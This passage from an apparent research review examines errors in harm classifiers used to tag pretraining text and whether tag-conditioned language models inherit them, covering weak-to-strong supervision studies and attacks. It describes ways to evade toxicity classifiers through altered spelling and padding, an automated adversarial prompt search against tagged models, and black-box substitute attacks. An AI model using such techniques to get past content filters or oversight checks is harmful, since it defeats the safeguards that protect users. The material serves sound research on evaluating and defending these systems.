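Harm classifiers can also miss harm because of the language a text is written in or where in the text the harm appears. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. They also cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. Prabhumoye and colleagues tagged samples of 2,000 tokens. Unless they split each sample into smaller pieces before scoring, the tag would have described only about the first twentieth of it.

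### What evasion tests reveal about the cues

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) also tried to fool a harm classifier deliberately, in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. They took nine insulting phrases from Perspective's demonstration website and slightly changed the spelling, punctuation or spacing of the offensive words. A person could still read the insults, but the toxicity scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. When they negated the original phrases, the scores stayed at 65–84%. The score evidently depended much more on recognising an insulting word than on what the sentence claimed.

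Gröndahl and colleagues ran similar tests on seven academic classifiers. They altered words, altered the boundaries between words, or added unrelated harmless words, and most of these changes reduced detection considerably. Altering words and boundaries reduced detection more in classifiers that look up whole words than in those that process individual characters. Adding harmless words reduced it in both types. This suggests that the classifiers were weighing hateful words against harmless ones, although a threat is no less threatening when harmless text surrounds it. The same weighing could affect how classifiers score ordinary web pages, where a hateful paragraph often sits among many harmless ones.

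In the same paper, a classifier trained on personal attacks in Wikipedia comments had an F1 score of 0.86 on similar comments but between 0.24 and 0.50 on three collections of tweets. When Gröndahl and colleagues retrained classifiers of different designs on the same data, all performed about equally well. The choice of data and labelling criteria mattered more than the design, and the team concluded that even the neural networks had learned something close to lists of short word sequences.

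One classifier correctly passed 89% of tweets that were offensive but not hateful, while the others passed between 23% and 40%. It did better because its vocabulary was small, not because it could tell swearing from hatred. On average, more than 40% of the words in these tweets were missing from its vocabulary, and it had learned to associate unknown words with harmless text.

Perspective has improved in some respects. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues retested Hosseini's altered phrases and got much higher scores than the original team had, although their own combination of changes still brought every phrase below 0.40. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), a paper on negated insults, reports no significant improvement since Hosseini's work. The findings may be compatible, since the 2018 retest covered altered spelling and punctuation. A classifier can handle a misspelling by learning another form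 of the word, but to handle negation it has to determine what the sentence asserts.

### A scorer that changes, and then closes

Perspective's rule has changed repeatedly, often without notice, so the classifier's rule, c, is not always the fixed function assumed so far. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of about 99,000 text openings for testing whether models produce toxic continuations. The number of openings counted as toxic fell by 46%, from 21,744 in the published version, scored before September 2020, to 11,676 in February 2023. About 10,000 had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had gone the other way.

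The text hadn't changed, so if there is a fixed fact about whether each opening is toxic, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong each time they differed. The error rates of the two versions on this collection must add up to at least 10%. The collection deliberately includes far more toxic text than the web does, so the figure would be lower for an ordinary corpus. The newer version's lower scores could reflect fewer false positives, more false negatives, or both, so they don't by themselves show that it is better.

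The drift also affects comparisons between language models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored existing outputs from 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark, and one model rose from 35th place to 23rd. The same problem could arise for a tag-conditioned model if its developers tagged the corpus with one version of a scorer and graded the output with another.

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says it will remain active only until December 31. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which researchers can continue to study. Once the service closes, however, they won't be able to score new sentences with it, which will make it harder to run careful tests on models whose tags came from Perspective. Detoxify doesn't have this problem, because anyone can download it.

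### Labellers built from large language models

Developers have increasingly turned to language models for labels. Of the two classifiers in the safety pretraining project, one was Qwen 2.5-7B, a language model following the same rubric as GPT-4o-mini, and the other was a small network fine-tuned on GPT-4o-mini's scores. In an appendix, Maini and colleagues compare each of them, and the higher of their two scores, with GPT-4o-mini's reference scores on about 3,000 held-out web pages. GPT-4o-mini had given 2,548 of them a score of 0, meaning entirely safe, and 453 a score of 1 or more. The counts they publish give these errors:

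| Scorer | Safe pages scored 1 or more (of 2,548) | Unsafe pages scored 0 (of 453) |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 191 | 102 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 621 | 48 |
| Higher of the two | 671 | 22 |

The combined scorer misses few unsafe pages, but it flags 26% of the safe ones. Of the 1,102 pages it flags, GPT-4o-mini had rated 61% entirely safe. Its F1 score averaged over the six severity levels is only 0.36, so it detects possible harm much better than it rates severity.

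Its accuracy at higher levels is harder to establish. Maini and colleagues report that it catches 75% of pages with a reference score of 3 or more, but their published counts give 87%. The counts also show it scoring 101 safe pages at 3 or more, although its two components together did so at most 52 times.

Older tools did far worse against the same reference. Llama Guard, an open model for detecting unsafe chatbot conversations, caught 10% of the pages scored 1 or more, and a profanity checker caught 3%. Part of this gap arises because the rubric gives 1 point for mild profanity or a passing reference to alcohol, and 2 points for brief mentions of political or religious beliefs, none of which Llama Guard was designed to catch. But even among pages scored 3 or more, Llama Guard caught only 26% and the profanity checker 9%. Since the profanity checker misses so much, the reference labels must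 depend on much more than swear words.

The appendix also includes examples from smaller language models that the team tried and rejected:

- Llama 3.1-8B gave 4 out of 5 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, which opened with a joke about the sun as a "massive glowing ball". The stated reason was a suggestion of self-harm and possible radiation exposure.
- A smaller Llama model gave 3 to a regional climate forecast, citing financial advice and harmful activity.
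- Qwen 2.5-1.5B gave 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for young children, citing illegal activity.

The first looks like an overreaction to alarming words. The worksheets have no obvious cue, and an error like that may be an accident, with no pattern for another model to learn. However, Maini and colleagues did find a general tendency. The Llama models often gave scores of 4 or 5 to pages that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers rated 0.

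The scoring procedure may also make longer pages look more harmful than they are. The small network can process only 512 tokens at a time, so the team split longer pages into chunks and kept the highest score. Each additional chunk adds another chance of a false positive. If the network wrongly flagged 4% of harmless chunks, independently of one another, it would flag a harmless page of ten chunks 34% of the time (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34).

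The choice of training examples could introduce another quirk. For one version of the small network, Maini and colleagues added 9,000 toxic examples from ToxiGen, Jigsaw's comment data and the forum 4chan, while most of the safe examples came from ordinary web pages. Including ToxiGen should help the network detect implicit hatred. But a network trained on this mixture could partly separate harmful from safe text by whether it reads like a forum comment, much as Jigsaw's early classifier relied on the word "gay". Dixon and colleagues' remedy would be to add harmless comments from the same kinds of source.

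All of these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, so they can't show where GPT-4o-mini itself is wrong. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, May 2026) examines that kind of error in classifiers that score web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, which many developers use to select pretraining text. These classifiers are also small networks trained to copy a large model's ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation.

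All three classifiers they tested gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. The mean score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the best known of the three, rose from 1.19 to 1.49. With a pass mark of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages failed before rewriting and passed afterward, depending on the classifier. They also sorted pages into 26 subject areas and scored 20,000 from each with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Rewriting raised the average score in every area.

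Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to rate 100 documents using the labelling model's instructions, to find out whether the fault lay in the small networks or in the labels they had learned from. Three people rated each document, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below the labelling model's. This is good evidence that the labelling model's scores were too high, but the gap is probably not typical, because they chose the documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting. Some of the increase after rewriting may also be justified, since a well-organised page can be easier to learn from than a messy one with the same facts.

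The study shows that a labeller built from a large language model can respond to style even when it is supposed to measure a property of the content. The study didn't measure harm scores, but if harm labellers respond to an encyclopaedic tone in the same way, they would be more likely to pass the courteous paragraph about turning away tenants.

### Which errors can a language model learn?

A model pretrained on tagged text can learn only the classifier quirks that appear regularly in its corpus, so the classifier's worst failures in lab tests aren't necessarily the ones that matter.

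Swearing, identity terms and dialect are all easily common enough for a model to learn. The word "gay" appeared in one of every 200 of the Wikipedia comments. Even if it were fifty times rarer in a general corpus, it would be as common as the identity term in the earlier calculation, which a model would meet thousands of times. These cues are also visible in the wording, so a small model could pick them up early. An encyclopaedic tone is harder to define, but it occurs throughout the web, and language models are good at recognising style.

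If one sentence in ten million contained a particular spelling of an insult, disguised to evade a classifier, a corpus the size of Korbak and colleagues' would hold about 17 of them, too few to teach the model much. Studies of evasion are still useful because they reveal what the classifier responds to. If breaking up an insulting word makes the score drop sharply, the score must depend heavily on that word. It will also do so in every ordinary sentence where people use the word normally, and the corpus contains thousands of those.

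What counts as rare, though, depends on the size of the corpus. A trillion tokens would hold about 50 billion sentences, and 5,000 of them would contain that disguised spelling. People can also make a rare error common on purpose. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that malicious actors could write web pages to get past quality classifiers, and someone who published enough of these pages would supply the missing examples.

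A model has to learn a false positive on an identity term as an exception to the usual acceptable tag, but it can reproduce a blind spot without learning anything specific. In the earlier example of a million sentences, about 95% had the acceptable tag. A model with no concept of implicit hatred would treat a courteous racist paragraph like any other text and give that tag a probability of 0.95. If the classifier always passes such paragraphs, the model's loss is only 0.07 bits on each. A model that recognised the paragraph as harmful, and had learned only that the classifier catches 80% of harmful text, would give the acceptable tag a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 2.3 bits. To match the classifier, it would have to learn that implicit hatred is an exception to that 80% rate.

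## Do models trained on imperfect labels copy the labeller's errors?

Models trained on imperfect labels often copy the labeller's errors when the errors follow a simple pattern, and do so much less when the errors are irregular. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, but a tag-conditioned model generates text, so the evidence supports only conditional predictions about tagged pretraining.

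A model can also learn the wrong rule from entirely correct labels. Researchers have studied this case for longer, and their work shows which rules neural networks tend to learn.

### Shortcuts and the HANS test

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on new data from the same source, but fails on systematically different data where the intended rule would still work. To illustrate this, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. It had learned position, and nothing in the training data indicated that shape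 was the intended feature.

Language models take shortcuts too. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studies natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could infer this from the grammar, or just from the fact that the second sentence reuses words from the first. In MNLI, a standard training set for the task, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support this word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right on 89% of those pairs. In about half of the exceptions, only the first sentence contained a negation, so a model could handle them with a second simple rule and keep the first.

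McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. Half of the pairs break the word-overlap rule or one of two narrower versions of it. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, which was one of the best language models available at the time. All four did well on MNLI's own test. On the HANS pairs that break the rules, accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT got none of the pairs that swap subject and object right, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Earlier research had found that BERT does well on grammatical tasks that require telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the information it needed and didn't use it. Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data made the failures less severe.

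The MNLI labels followed the intended rule and contradicted the word-overlap cue about one time in ten. Each exception counted against the cue in training, but models still learned it. If a harm classifier has a quirk, such as flagging a certain word every time, the tags always agree with that cue, and the training objective rewards a model for learning it. Models should therefore learn cues of this kind too.

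### Why simple, common cues come first

Part of the explanation is how training adjusts a network. When a model learns to predict a yes-or-no label using the usual log-probability objective, each example pushes its score by an amount proportional to the gap between the label (0 or 1) and the predicted probability. At the start, when the model predicts 0.5 for everything, every example pushes with a strength of 0.5. A swear word that appears in thousands of flagged passages produces thousands of pushes in the same direction, while a subtler sign of harm produces fewer, less consistent pushes.

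Once the swear word lets the model predict "harmful" with probability 0.95, the training signal from each of those passages has a strength of only 0.05. The passages may contain plenty of other evidence about what makes text harmful, but the model now learns from it at a tenth of the original rate.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, observed this effect in CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. When they trained a model to predict the label, the training signal from comments that fit the common pattern quickly vanished. Toxic comments about Black people didn't fit that pattern, and their signal started high but eventually faded too. Other researchers have argued that by this point a model tends to memorise the remaining exceptions.

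Networks also tend to fit simple functions first, as Harris and colleagues noted. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, cite evidence that this preference for consistent patterns over noise extends to language model pretraining. This suggests that a model pretrained on tagged text first connects the harmful tag with slurs and swear words, then refines that rule only as far as needed to account for the tags it doesn't yet explain.

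### Random errors average out, but regular ones can be learned

A classifier can be accurate even when many of its training labels are wrong. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one. The networks still got more than 90% of test images right.

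Random labels spread evenly over the ten digits, so among 101 images of a 3, about 11 have the label "3" and about 10 have each of the other labels. The right label is still the most common, so the network can learn it, but the narrow margin means it needs a larger training set.

Rolnick and colleagues report similar results when the wrong labels favoured digits that are easy to confuse with the right one. But the right label was still the most common in those tests, and accuracy fell to about 50% when a wrong label became equally common. A harm classifier that flags every sentence in which someone describes himself as gay gives all of those sentences the wrong tag, so the model has no majority of right tags to learn from.

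A trained classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors are repeatable. Whether they act as random noise depends on the student, the model that learns from the labels. An error is effectively noise if the student can't learn any pattern that predicts it. The same errors could therefore be noise to a small language model but follow a rule that a larger one can learn.

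A study from November 2026 compared random and regular errors at the same rate. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, used Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters that reads a message and picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. A large language model had written all 2,818 training examples and their labels. Khan and Misri deliberately corrupted some of the training labels and measured accuracy on 1,065 test examples with uncorrupted labels:

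| Training labels | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 86.9% | |
| 10% replaced at random | 86.7% | −0.2 points |
| 20% replaced at random | 83.5% | −3.4 points |
| 40% replaced at random | 78.1% | −8.7 points |
| 20% replaced by a fixed, easily confused option | 79.4% | −7.4 points |

In the last row, wrong labels followed a fixed pattern, so that mislabelled login questions, for example, were always labelled as password questions. These regular errors did more than twice as much harm as the same number of random ones. Khan and Misri estimate that the training set with 20% random errors was worth about 1,100 clean examples, and the one with 20% regular errors about 455.

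The comparison is limited because each corrupted result comes from a single training run. Khan and Misri also chose the partners based on which options uncorrupted models confused on the test examples, which may exaggerate the damage. The regular errors were both plausible and concentrated on one option, so the experiment can't show which property did the harm. About 80% of the labels were still right, though, so a model trained on labels from a harm classifier that always errs on some kind of text faces a harder problem.

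Language models' labelling errors seem to be partly regular. In Khan and Misri's test, a second model from a different family disagreed with the labels on 3.5% of the test examples. In questions with several options, it chose the option easily confused with the labelled one in 11 to 16 of 33 disagreements, depending on how Khan and Misri excluded the disputed examples when identifying confusable pairs. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have given about 9. They also cite NoiseBench, a 2024 benchmark for recognising names in text, which found that real labelling errors, including those of language models, are considerably harder to cope with than simulated ones.

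### Strong students of weak labellers

Developers of tag-conditioned models might hope that a language model will outgrow a crude labelling classifier because it learns so much about harm from the rest of its training text. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a similar hope at OpenAI. They wanted to know how well people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they used a weak model as a stand-in for the people. Each experiment had three steps:

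1. They fine-tuned a small model (the supervisor) on correct labels and had it label new examples.
2. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model (the student) on the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They fine-tuned the same larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could have done (the ceiling).

Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

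share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60%, recovering none of it.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but the share they recovered varied widely. On 22 language datasets, on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, it was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were closer in size. The hardest task was predicting which of two chatbot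 answers people would prefer, where the students usually recovered only about 10%. Judging harm partly resembles both the ethics datasets and the preference task, so it isn't clear which result is the better guide.

Burns and colleagues also measured how often students gave the same answer as their supervisors. The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have repeated some mistakes. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the two share a wrong answer in at least 10% of cases. But larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to imitate.

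That trend is encouraging but hard to interpret. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a student that errs where its supervisor errs automatically agrees with it. A student trained on correct labels would also get many of the hard questions wrong, so the repeated mistakes include both copied errors and independent ones. A larger student makes fewer independent errors, so its agreement with the supervisor's mistakes would fall even if it copied as much as before. Separating the two would require testing the same student on those questions after training it on correct labels, and the published agreement curves don't include that comparison.

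The course of training gives clearer evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy against the correct answers often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. The student hadn't yet seen any example twice, so it must have been learning patterns in the supervisor's errors rather than memorising individual labels. On the language tasks, stopping each run at its best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, though finding that point requires the correct answers.

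A student model that gives its supervisor's answers may still contain better information internally. Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning pretrained models on a weak supervisor's flawed labels made the correct answers easier to read from the models' internal activations. They tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take those activations as input, and trained the probes on correct labels. The probes scored 72% on the original models and 78% on the fine-tuned ones. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%.

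EleutherAI, an open research group, replicated OpenAI's basic result, finding consistent weak-to-strong generalization across 21 language datasets with two openly available models, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B. Most of the group's attempts to improve on the standard training failed. The possible exception was an extra term in the training objective that rewards a student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. Burns and colleagues had found that a similar term raised the recovered share on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the size gap between labeller and student was largest, mainly because students imitated fewer mistakes.

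Theorists have since looked for conditions that guarantee the effect. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* distinguishes two ways a student can surpass its teacher, by correcting wrong labels and by doing well on kinds of examples that the teacher was too unsure to label. It also derives a bound on the student's error that depends partly on the structure of the data. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, analyse a simplified setting in which the student has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. These results help explain how a student can do better than its labels, but they don't establish that a language model pretrained on harm tags meets the conditions.

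### What happens when errors are easy to imitate

The results most relevant to tagged pretraining may be in an appendix, where Burns and colleagues varied the pattern of the supervisor's errors but not their number. In one experiment, the supervisor was a linear classifier that judged answers to science questions using only some of a language model's internal features. The student was a linear classifier that could use all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features. It was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When Burns and colleagues replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

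They then combined the two kinds of error by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student filtered out the random errors but kept the regular ones, so its accuracy was close to the supervisor's original accuracy.

Another experiment flipped the labels of the longest examples. Students picked up this error much faster than the errors of a real weak model. Models trained on tagged web pages could pick up a similar error, because Maini and colleagues' chunk-by-chunk scoring is more likely to flag long harmless pages than short ones.

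In the most extreme version, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to each prompt stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. Students then recovered an average of 0.2% of the performance gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. The pretrained student's better understanding of the task didn't stop it from copying the supervisor's errors once there was an easier way to match the labels. A classifier that flags every passage with a certain swear word creates nearly the same situation, because the word reveals the verdict.

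### Substitute models and shared weaknesses

Security researchers also train students on a classifier's outputs to find inputs that will fool it. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this with an image classifier that they could reach only through an online service. They sent it images and trained a substitute network on the labels it returned. They then altered images slightly so that the substitute would misclassify them. The original classifier also misclassified 84% of the altered images, although the attack used neither its parameters nor its training data.

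This is weaker evidence than it first appears that a student acquires its labeller's weaknesses along with its judgements. Adversarial examples, as researchers call such altered inputs, often also transfer between networks trained separately on correct labels. According to research that Geirhos and colleagues describe, this happens because the alterations change patterns that people can't see but that help to predict the label. Two networks could discover the same patterns independently. If so, the shared weakness comes from the data, and the substitute would have had some of it even with a perfect labeller.

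Papernot and colleagues also generated new images to find where the classifier's output changes. Tagged pretraining has no such step, since the classifier scores only text that people have already written. A tag-conditioned model is therefore unlikely to learn much about how its classifier responds to insults disguised in unusual ways. It could still miss the same insults if both models rely on swear words, because a misspelling that keeps one from detecting a swear word may do the same to the other.

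### Students that write

A classifier usually reports the most probable label, which can hide much of what it has learned from errors. Suppose a fifth of the labels for some kind of example are wrong at random. A classifier trained on these labels can learn that the right label has a probability of 80% and the wrong one 20%, and it will then report the right label every time. A language model usually samples from its probabilities, so one that has learned the same probabilities will produce the wrong output a fifth of the time.

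An essay also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* uses typos to illustrate this point. A reader who can't predict where a textbook's typos will occur can still learn how common they are and reproduce them at about the same rate. Similarly, the concept learner in the earlier million-sentence example still writes harmful text as often as it occurs under the acceptable tag.

Khan and Misri's results show some of this effect. Their model's average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy without added label errors, but 12.3 points below it with 20% random errors. The model's first choice was still usually right, but it gave more probability to the alternatives. Part of the change may have occurred because the training procedure also used corrupted labels to adjust the model's confidence.

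The closest match to tagged pretraining is Li and colleagues' experiment on CivilComments, because their text model has the same form as the one Korbak and colleagues trained. They put a special token for "toxic" or "non-toxic" before each comment and trained a small language model from scratch to predict the comment. To classify a new comment, they measured how probable the model found it after each token and picked the token that made it more probable. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model to read the comment and predict the label. They measured accuracy on all comments and on the worst group, meaning the combination of label and demographic mention where each model did worst:

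| What the model learned to predict | All comments | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| The label, from the comment | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The comment, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The comment, from the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Putting the label first greatly reduced the model's reliance on demographic cues but also lowered its overall accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the reduced reliance to the model having to predict the whole comment. It must keep learning about everything in the comment, so the training signal doesn't fade once a single cue has explained the label.

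The middle row of the table may matter for SafeBeam, the search procedure that reads the probability of a warning token as the model writes. There, too, the model predicts the text and also predicts a label from the text before it. In Li and colleagues' test, that arrangement was as prone to shortcuts as plain label prediction. Designs that put the tag before the text could therefore learn something closer to the concept than designs that read the tag as an alarm. (The warning token appears throughout a flagged passage, though, so it also affects how the model predicts the words that follow.)

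However, Li and colleagues treated the labels as correct. They also studied an artificial dataset with a core feature that determined the true label and a misleading feature that agreed with it 90% of the time. The generative method, which models the features given the label, almost ignored the misleading feature as long as the core feature predicted the label consistently. When they made the core feature noisier, the generative method did worse than the standard one. They conclude that generative classifiers rely on whichever features predict the label most consistently. For human labels, that is usually the concept, but for a classifier's tags it may be the surface cue the classifier relies on most.

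Chandra and colleagues trained small language models on a larger model's written solutions, all of which ended in the wrong answer. The small models had initially solved almost no problems in a number puzzle called Countdown, but after this training three of them solved between 16% and 21%. They solved between 34% and 38% when trained on solutions with correct answers. The small models evidently learned sound steps from the flawed solutions, but the errors still made them much less accurate. The mistakes in such solutions vary from one problem to the next, so the small models had few consistent errors to copy.

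Burns and colleagues' students had also finished pretraining before they saw any flawed labels, whereas the usual tag-conditioned model sees tags from the beginning. Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, tested whether image classifiers cope better with wrong labels if they first learn from the images alone. When 80% of the labels were wrong at random, a network trained from scratch classified 27.3% of test images correctly, compared with 57.2% for a network that had first learned from the same images without labels. With real human labelling errors in about 40% of the data, the improvement was smaller, from 72.7% to 78.7%. A tag-conditioned model falls between these cases because it learns about language and tags at the same time, so its early associations with the tags will form before it understands much about harm.

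### Predictions for tagged pretraining

A tag-conditioned model will probably copy a classifier's quirk if the quirk is simple and common. Quirks involving swear words and frequent identity terms are both, and the experiments with easily imitated errors all support this prediction. A model trained on tags from a classifier that is oversensitive to the word "gay" should use the word less often under the acceptable tag, including in harmless sentences. Using a larger language model is unlikely to help, because even a small one can learn a list of words.

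Complex and rare errors should mostly act as noise in training. The model will then learn a broader rule, and if that rule is close to the concept, it can do better than its labeller on those texts. This is the most plausible way for a tag-conditioned model to correct its classifier. But the errors still affect how often harmful text appears under the acceptable tag, and this doesn't help with a blind spot such as polite prejudice if the model has no concept of it.

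Some quirks are complex but common, such as a bias towards an encyclopaedic tone. A larger model could copy such quirks more than a small one, since it is better at recognising style. This would reverse the trend Burns and colleagues found.

The trend Burns and colleagues found also may not hold for a language model far larger than its labeller. Their students trained briefly on limited data, and they point out that with unlimited data a student should imitate its supervisor perfectly. Their science-question experiment used about 13,000 labels from the supervisor, while a corpus the size of Korbak and colleagues' has roughly 166 million tagged sentences, so a model trained on it has many more chances to learn each quirk. A large model should therefore keep its advantage longest on errors that are too rare or too irregular to learn even from that much text.

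The main experiments on tagged pretraining don't test language models much larger than the models that labelled their data. Korbak and colleagues' language models were the same size as the network inside their classifier, and Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models were smaller than the 7-billion-parameter model that supplied some of their labels.

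## Do tag-conditioned models produce less harm, and who measured it?

Tag-conditioned models' output is rated much less harmful than that of ordinary models. But the two main studies from 2023 graded the output with the same classifier that had supplied the tags, and a model can get a very low harm score from that classifier by copying its mistakes. The safety pretraining project used a separate judge. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) also lowered toxicity scores in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, but their tags were the documents' web addresses and did not come from a harm classifier.

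| Study | Models and data | Source of the tags | Grader | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | 124 million parameters; 3.32 billion tokens | Detoxify | Detoxify | Average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011 |
| Prabhumoye and colleagues | 357 million to 8.3 billion parameters; up to about 300 billion tokens | Perspective | Perspective | Toxicity probability fell by 61%, and by 70% in the largest model |
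| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion parameters; web text plus rewritten data | Qwen 2.5-7B and a small network | HarmBench classifier | Attack success fell from 38.8% to 8.3%, partly because of the rewritten data |
| Gao and colleagues | 1.6 billion parameters; 160 billion tokens | Web addresses | Detoxify | Toxicity fell several-fold under Wikipedia's address |

None of the four teams reports human ratings of the generated text.

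### Detoxify as labeller and grader

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model, between 10 and 128 tokens long, and scored them with Detoxify. The tag-conditioned model got no prompt except the "good" token. Its samples averaged 0.0011, about thirteen times lower than the 0.0141 average for an ordinary model. Measures of the worst samples were lower by a similar factor. Those measures matter because an average can hide a few very bad samples. If one sample in 70 scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the average would also be about 0.014.

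The average was still falling when training ended, and the team expects that more data would lower it further. That seems likely, but a further drop wouldn't show whether the model relies on a concept of harm or on a longer list of words, because seeing more tags would improve its predictions of Detoxify's classifications either way.

The model hadn't learned the classifier's rule completely. To get a "good" token, a training sentence had to stay within a toxicity score of 0.00056, and the average sample scored about twice that. (The comparison is rough, because Detoxify scored the training text sentence by sentence but scored each sample whole.)

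Filtering also worked well on toxicity, though not as well as tagging. Korbak and colleagues also tried taking partly trained ordinary models and using tags only for the last half or last tenth of the data. These models always scored worse than the model that had seen tags throughout. They conclude that alignment depends closely on how much feedback a model receives during training. The result would be the same if each extra tag taught the model a little more about Detoxify's quirks.

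They also tested the models against an automated adversary. They started with a pool of hostile prompts written by people, then repeated three steps for ten rounds:

1. They gave each new prompt to the model and recorded the average toxicity score of its replies.
2. They picked four prompts from the pool, favouring those that had drawn the highest scores.
3. They showed these four to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, and had it write 20 more prompts likely to get an offensive reply.

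After ten rounds, the tag-conditioned model's scores were still up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's, but they had risen with each round and showed no clear sign of levelling off. Prompts could therefore still make the model produce flagged text despite the "good" token.

Part of this weakness may come from the token's position. The "good" token came before the prompt, so it marked even a hostile prompt as if Detoxify had passed it. This combination was rare in training, where hostile sentences nearly always followed a "bad" token, and the words of the prompt may have outweighed the tag.

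The adversary also depended on Detoxify, because it kept the prompts whose replies Detoxify scored high. It therefore got better at making models swear. The courteous paragraph about turning away tenants would have scored low, so the search would have been unlikely to build on a prompt that produced it. Almost all the harm found in ten more rounds would have been the kind that Detoxify catches.

### Python style and personal data

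For Python code, the checker nearly defines the target, so a better score means better-styled code. Tagging improved the score, though filtering improved it more. As a control, the task shows that a language model can learn a fairly exact rule from tags and follow it when writing, but not which rule it would learn if the checker and the target differed.

In the personal-data task, the harm differed a great deal from what the detector measured. Korbak and colleagues wanted to stop models from leaking confidential information about living people. Their detector, Scrubadub, looks for patterns such as email addresses, credit card numbers and dates of birth, but it also counts the names of people, places and organisations. It would therefore normally count two pieces of personal information in a sentence about Shakespeare's years in London.

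The tag-conditioned model reached 0.0013 detections per character, or about one every 770 characters. The score was 0.0018 for a model that saw tags only in the last half of training and 0.0023 for one that saw them only in the last tenth. A model could improve this score by no longer writing phone numbers, or by writing less about named people and places. Names are far more common than phone numbers in most web text, so they probably account for much of the difference. Counting mentions of dead authors and capital cities in the samples would help show whether they do, but the published score combines all detections.

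### Perspective as labeller and grader

Prabhumoye and colleagues used every text opening in RealToxicityPrompts. They had each model write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every opening, and Perspective scored them. Their main measure, toxicity probability, is the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. The table gives the reduction compared with an ordinary model of the same size:

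| Method | 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters | 8.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 17% | 19.6% |
| INST (tags in English), no tag in the prompt | 5% to 10% | 13.4% |
| INST, non-toxic tag in the prompt | 61.3% | 69.5% |
| MEDA (toxicity number), non-toxic tag in the prompt | 54% | not tested |

The second and third rows come from the same models, with and without the tag in the prompt. They are the clearest evidence in any of the studies that the tag itself affects the output. Training on tagged text changed the models' ordinary behaviour only slightly, but putting the tag in the prompt strongly affected Perspective's score.

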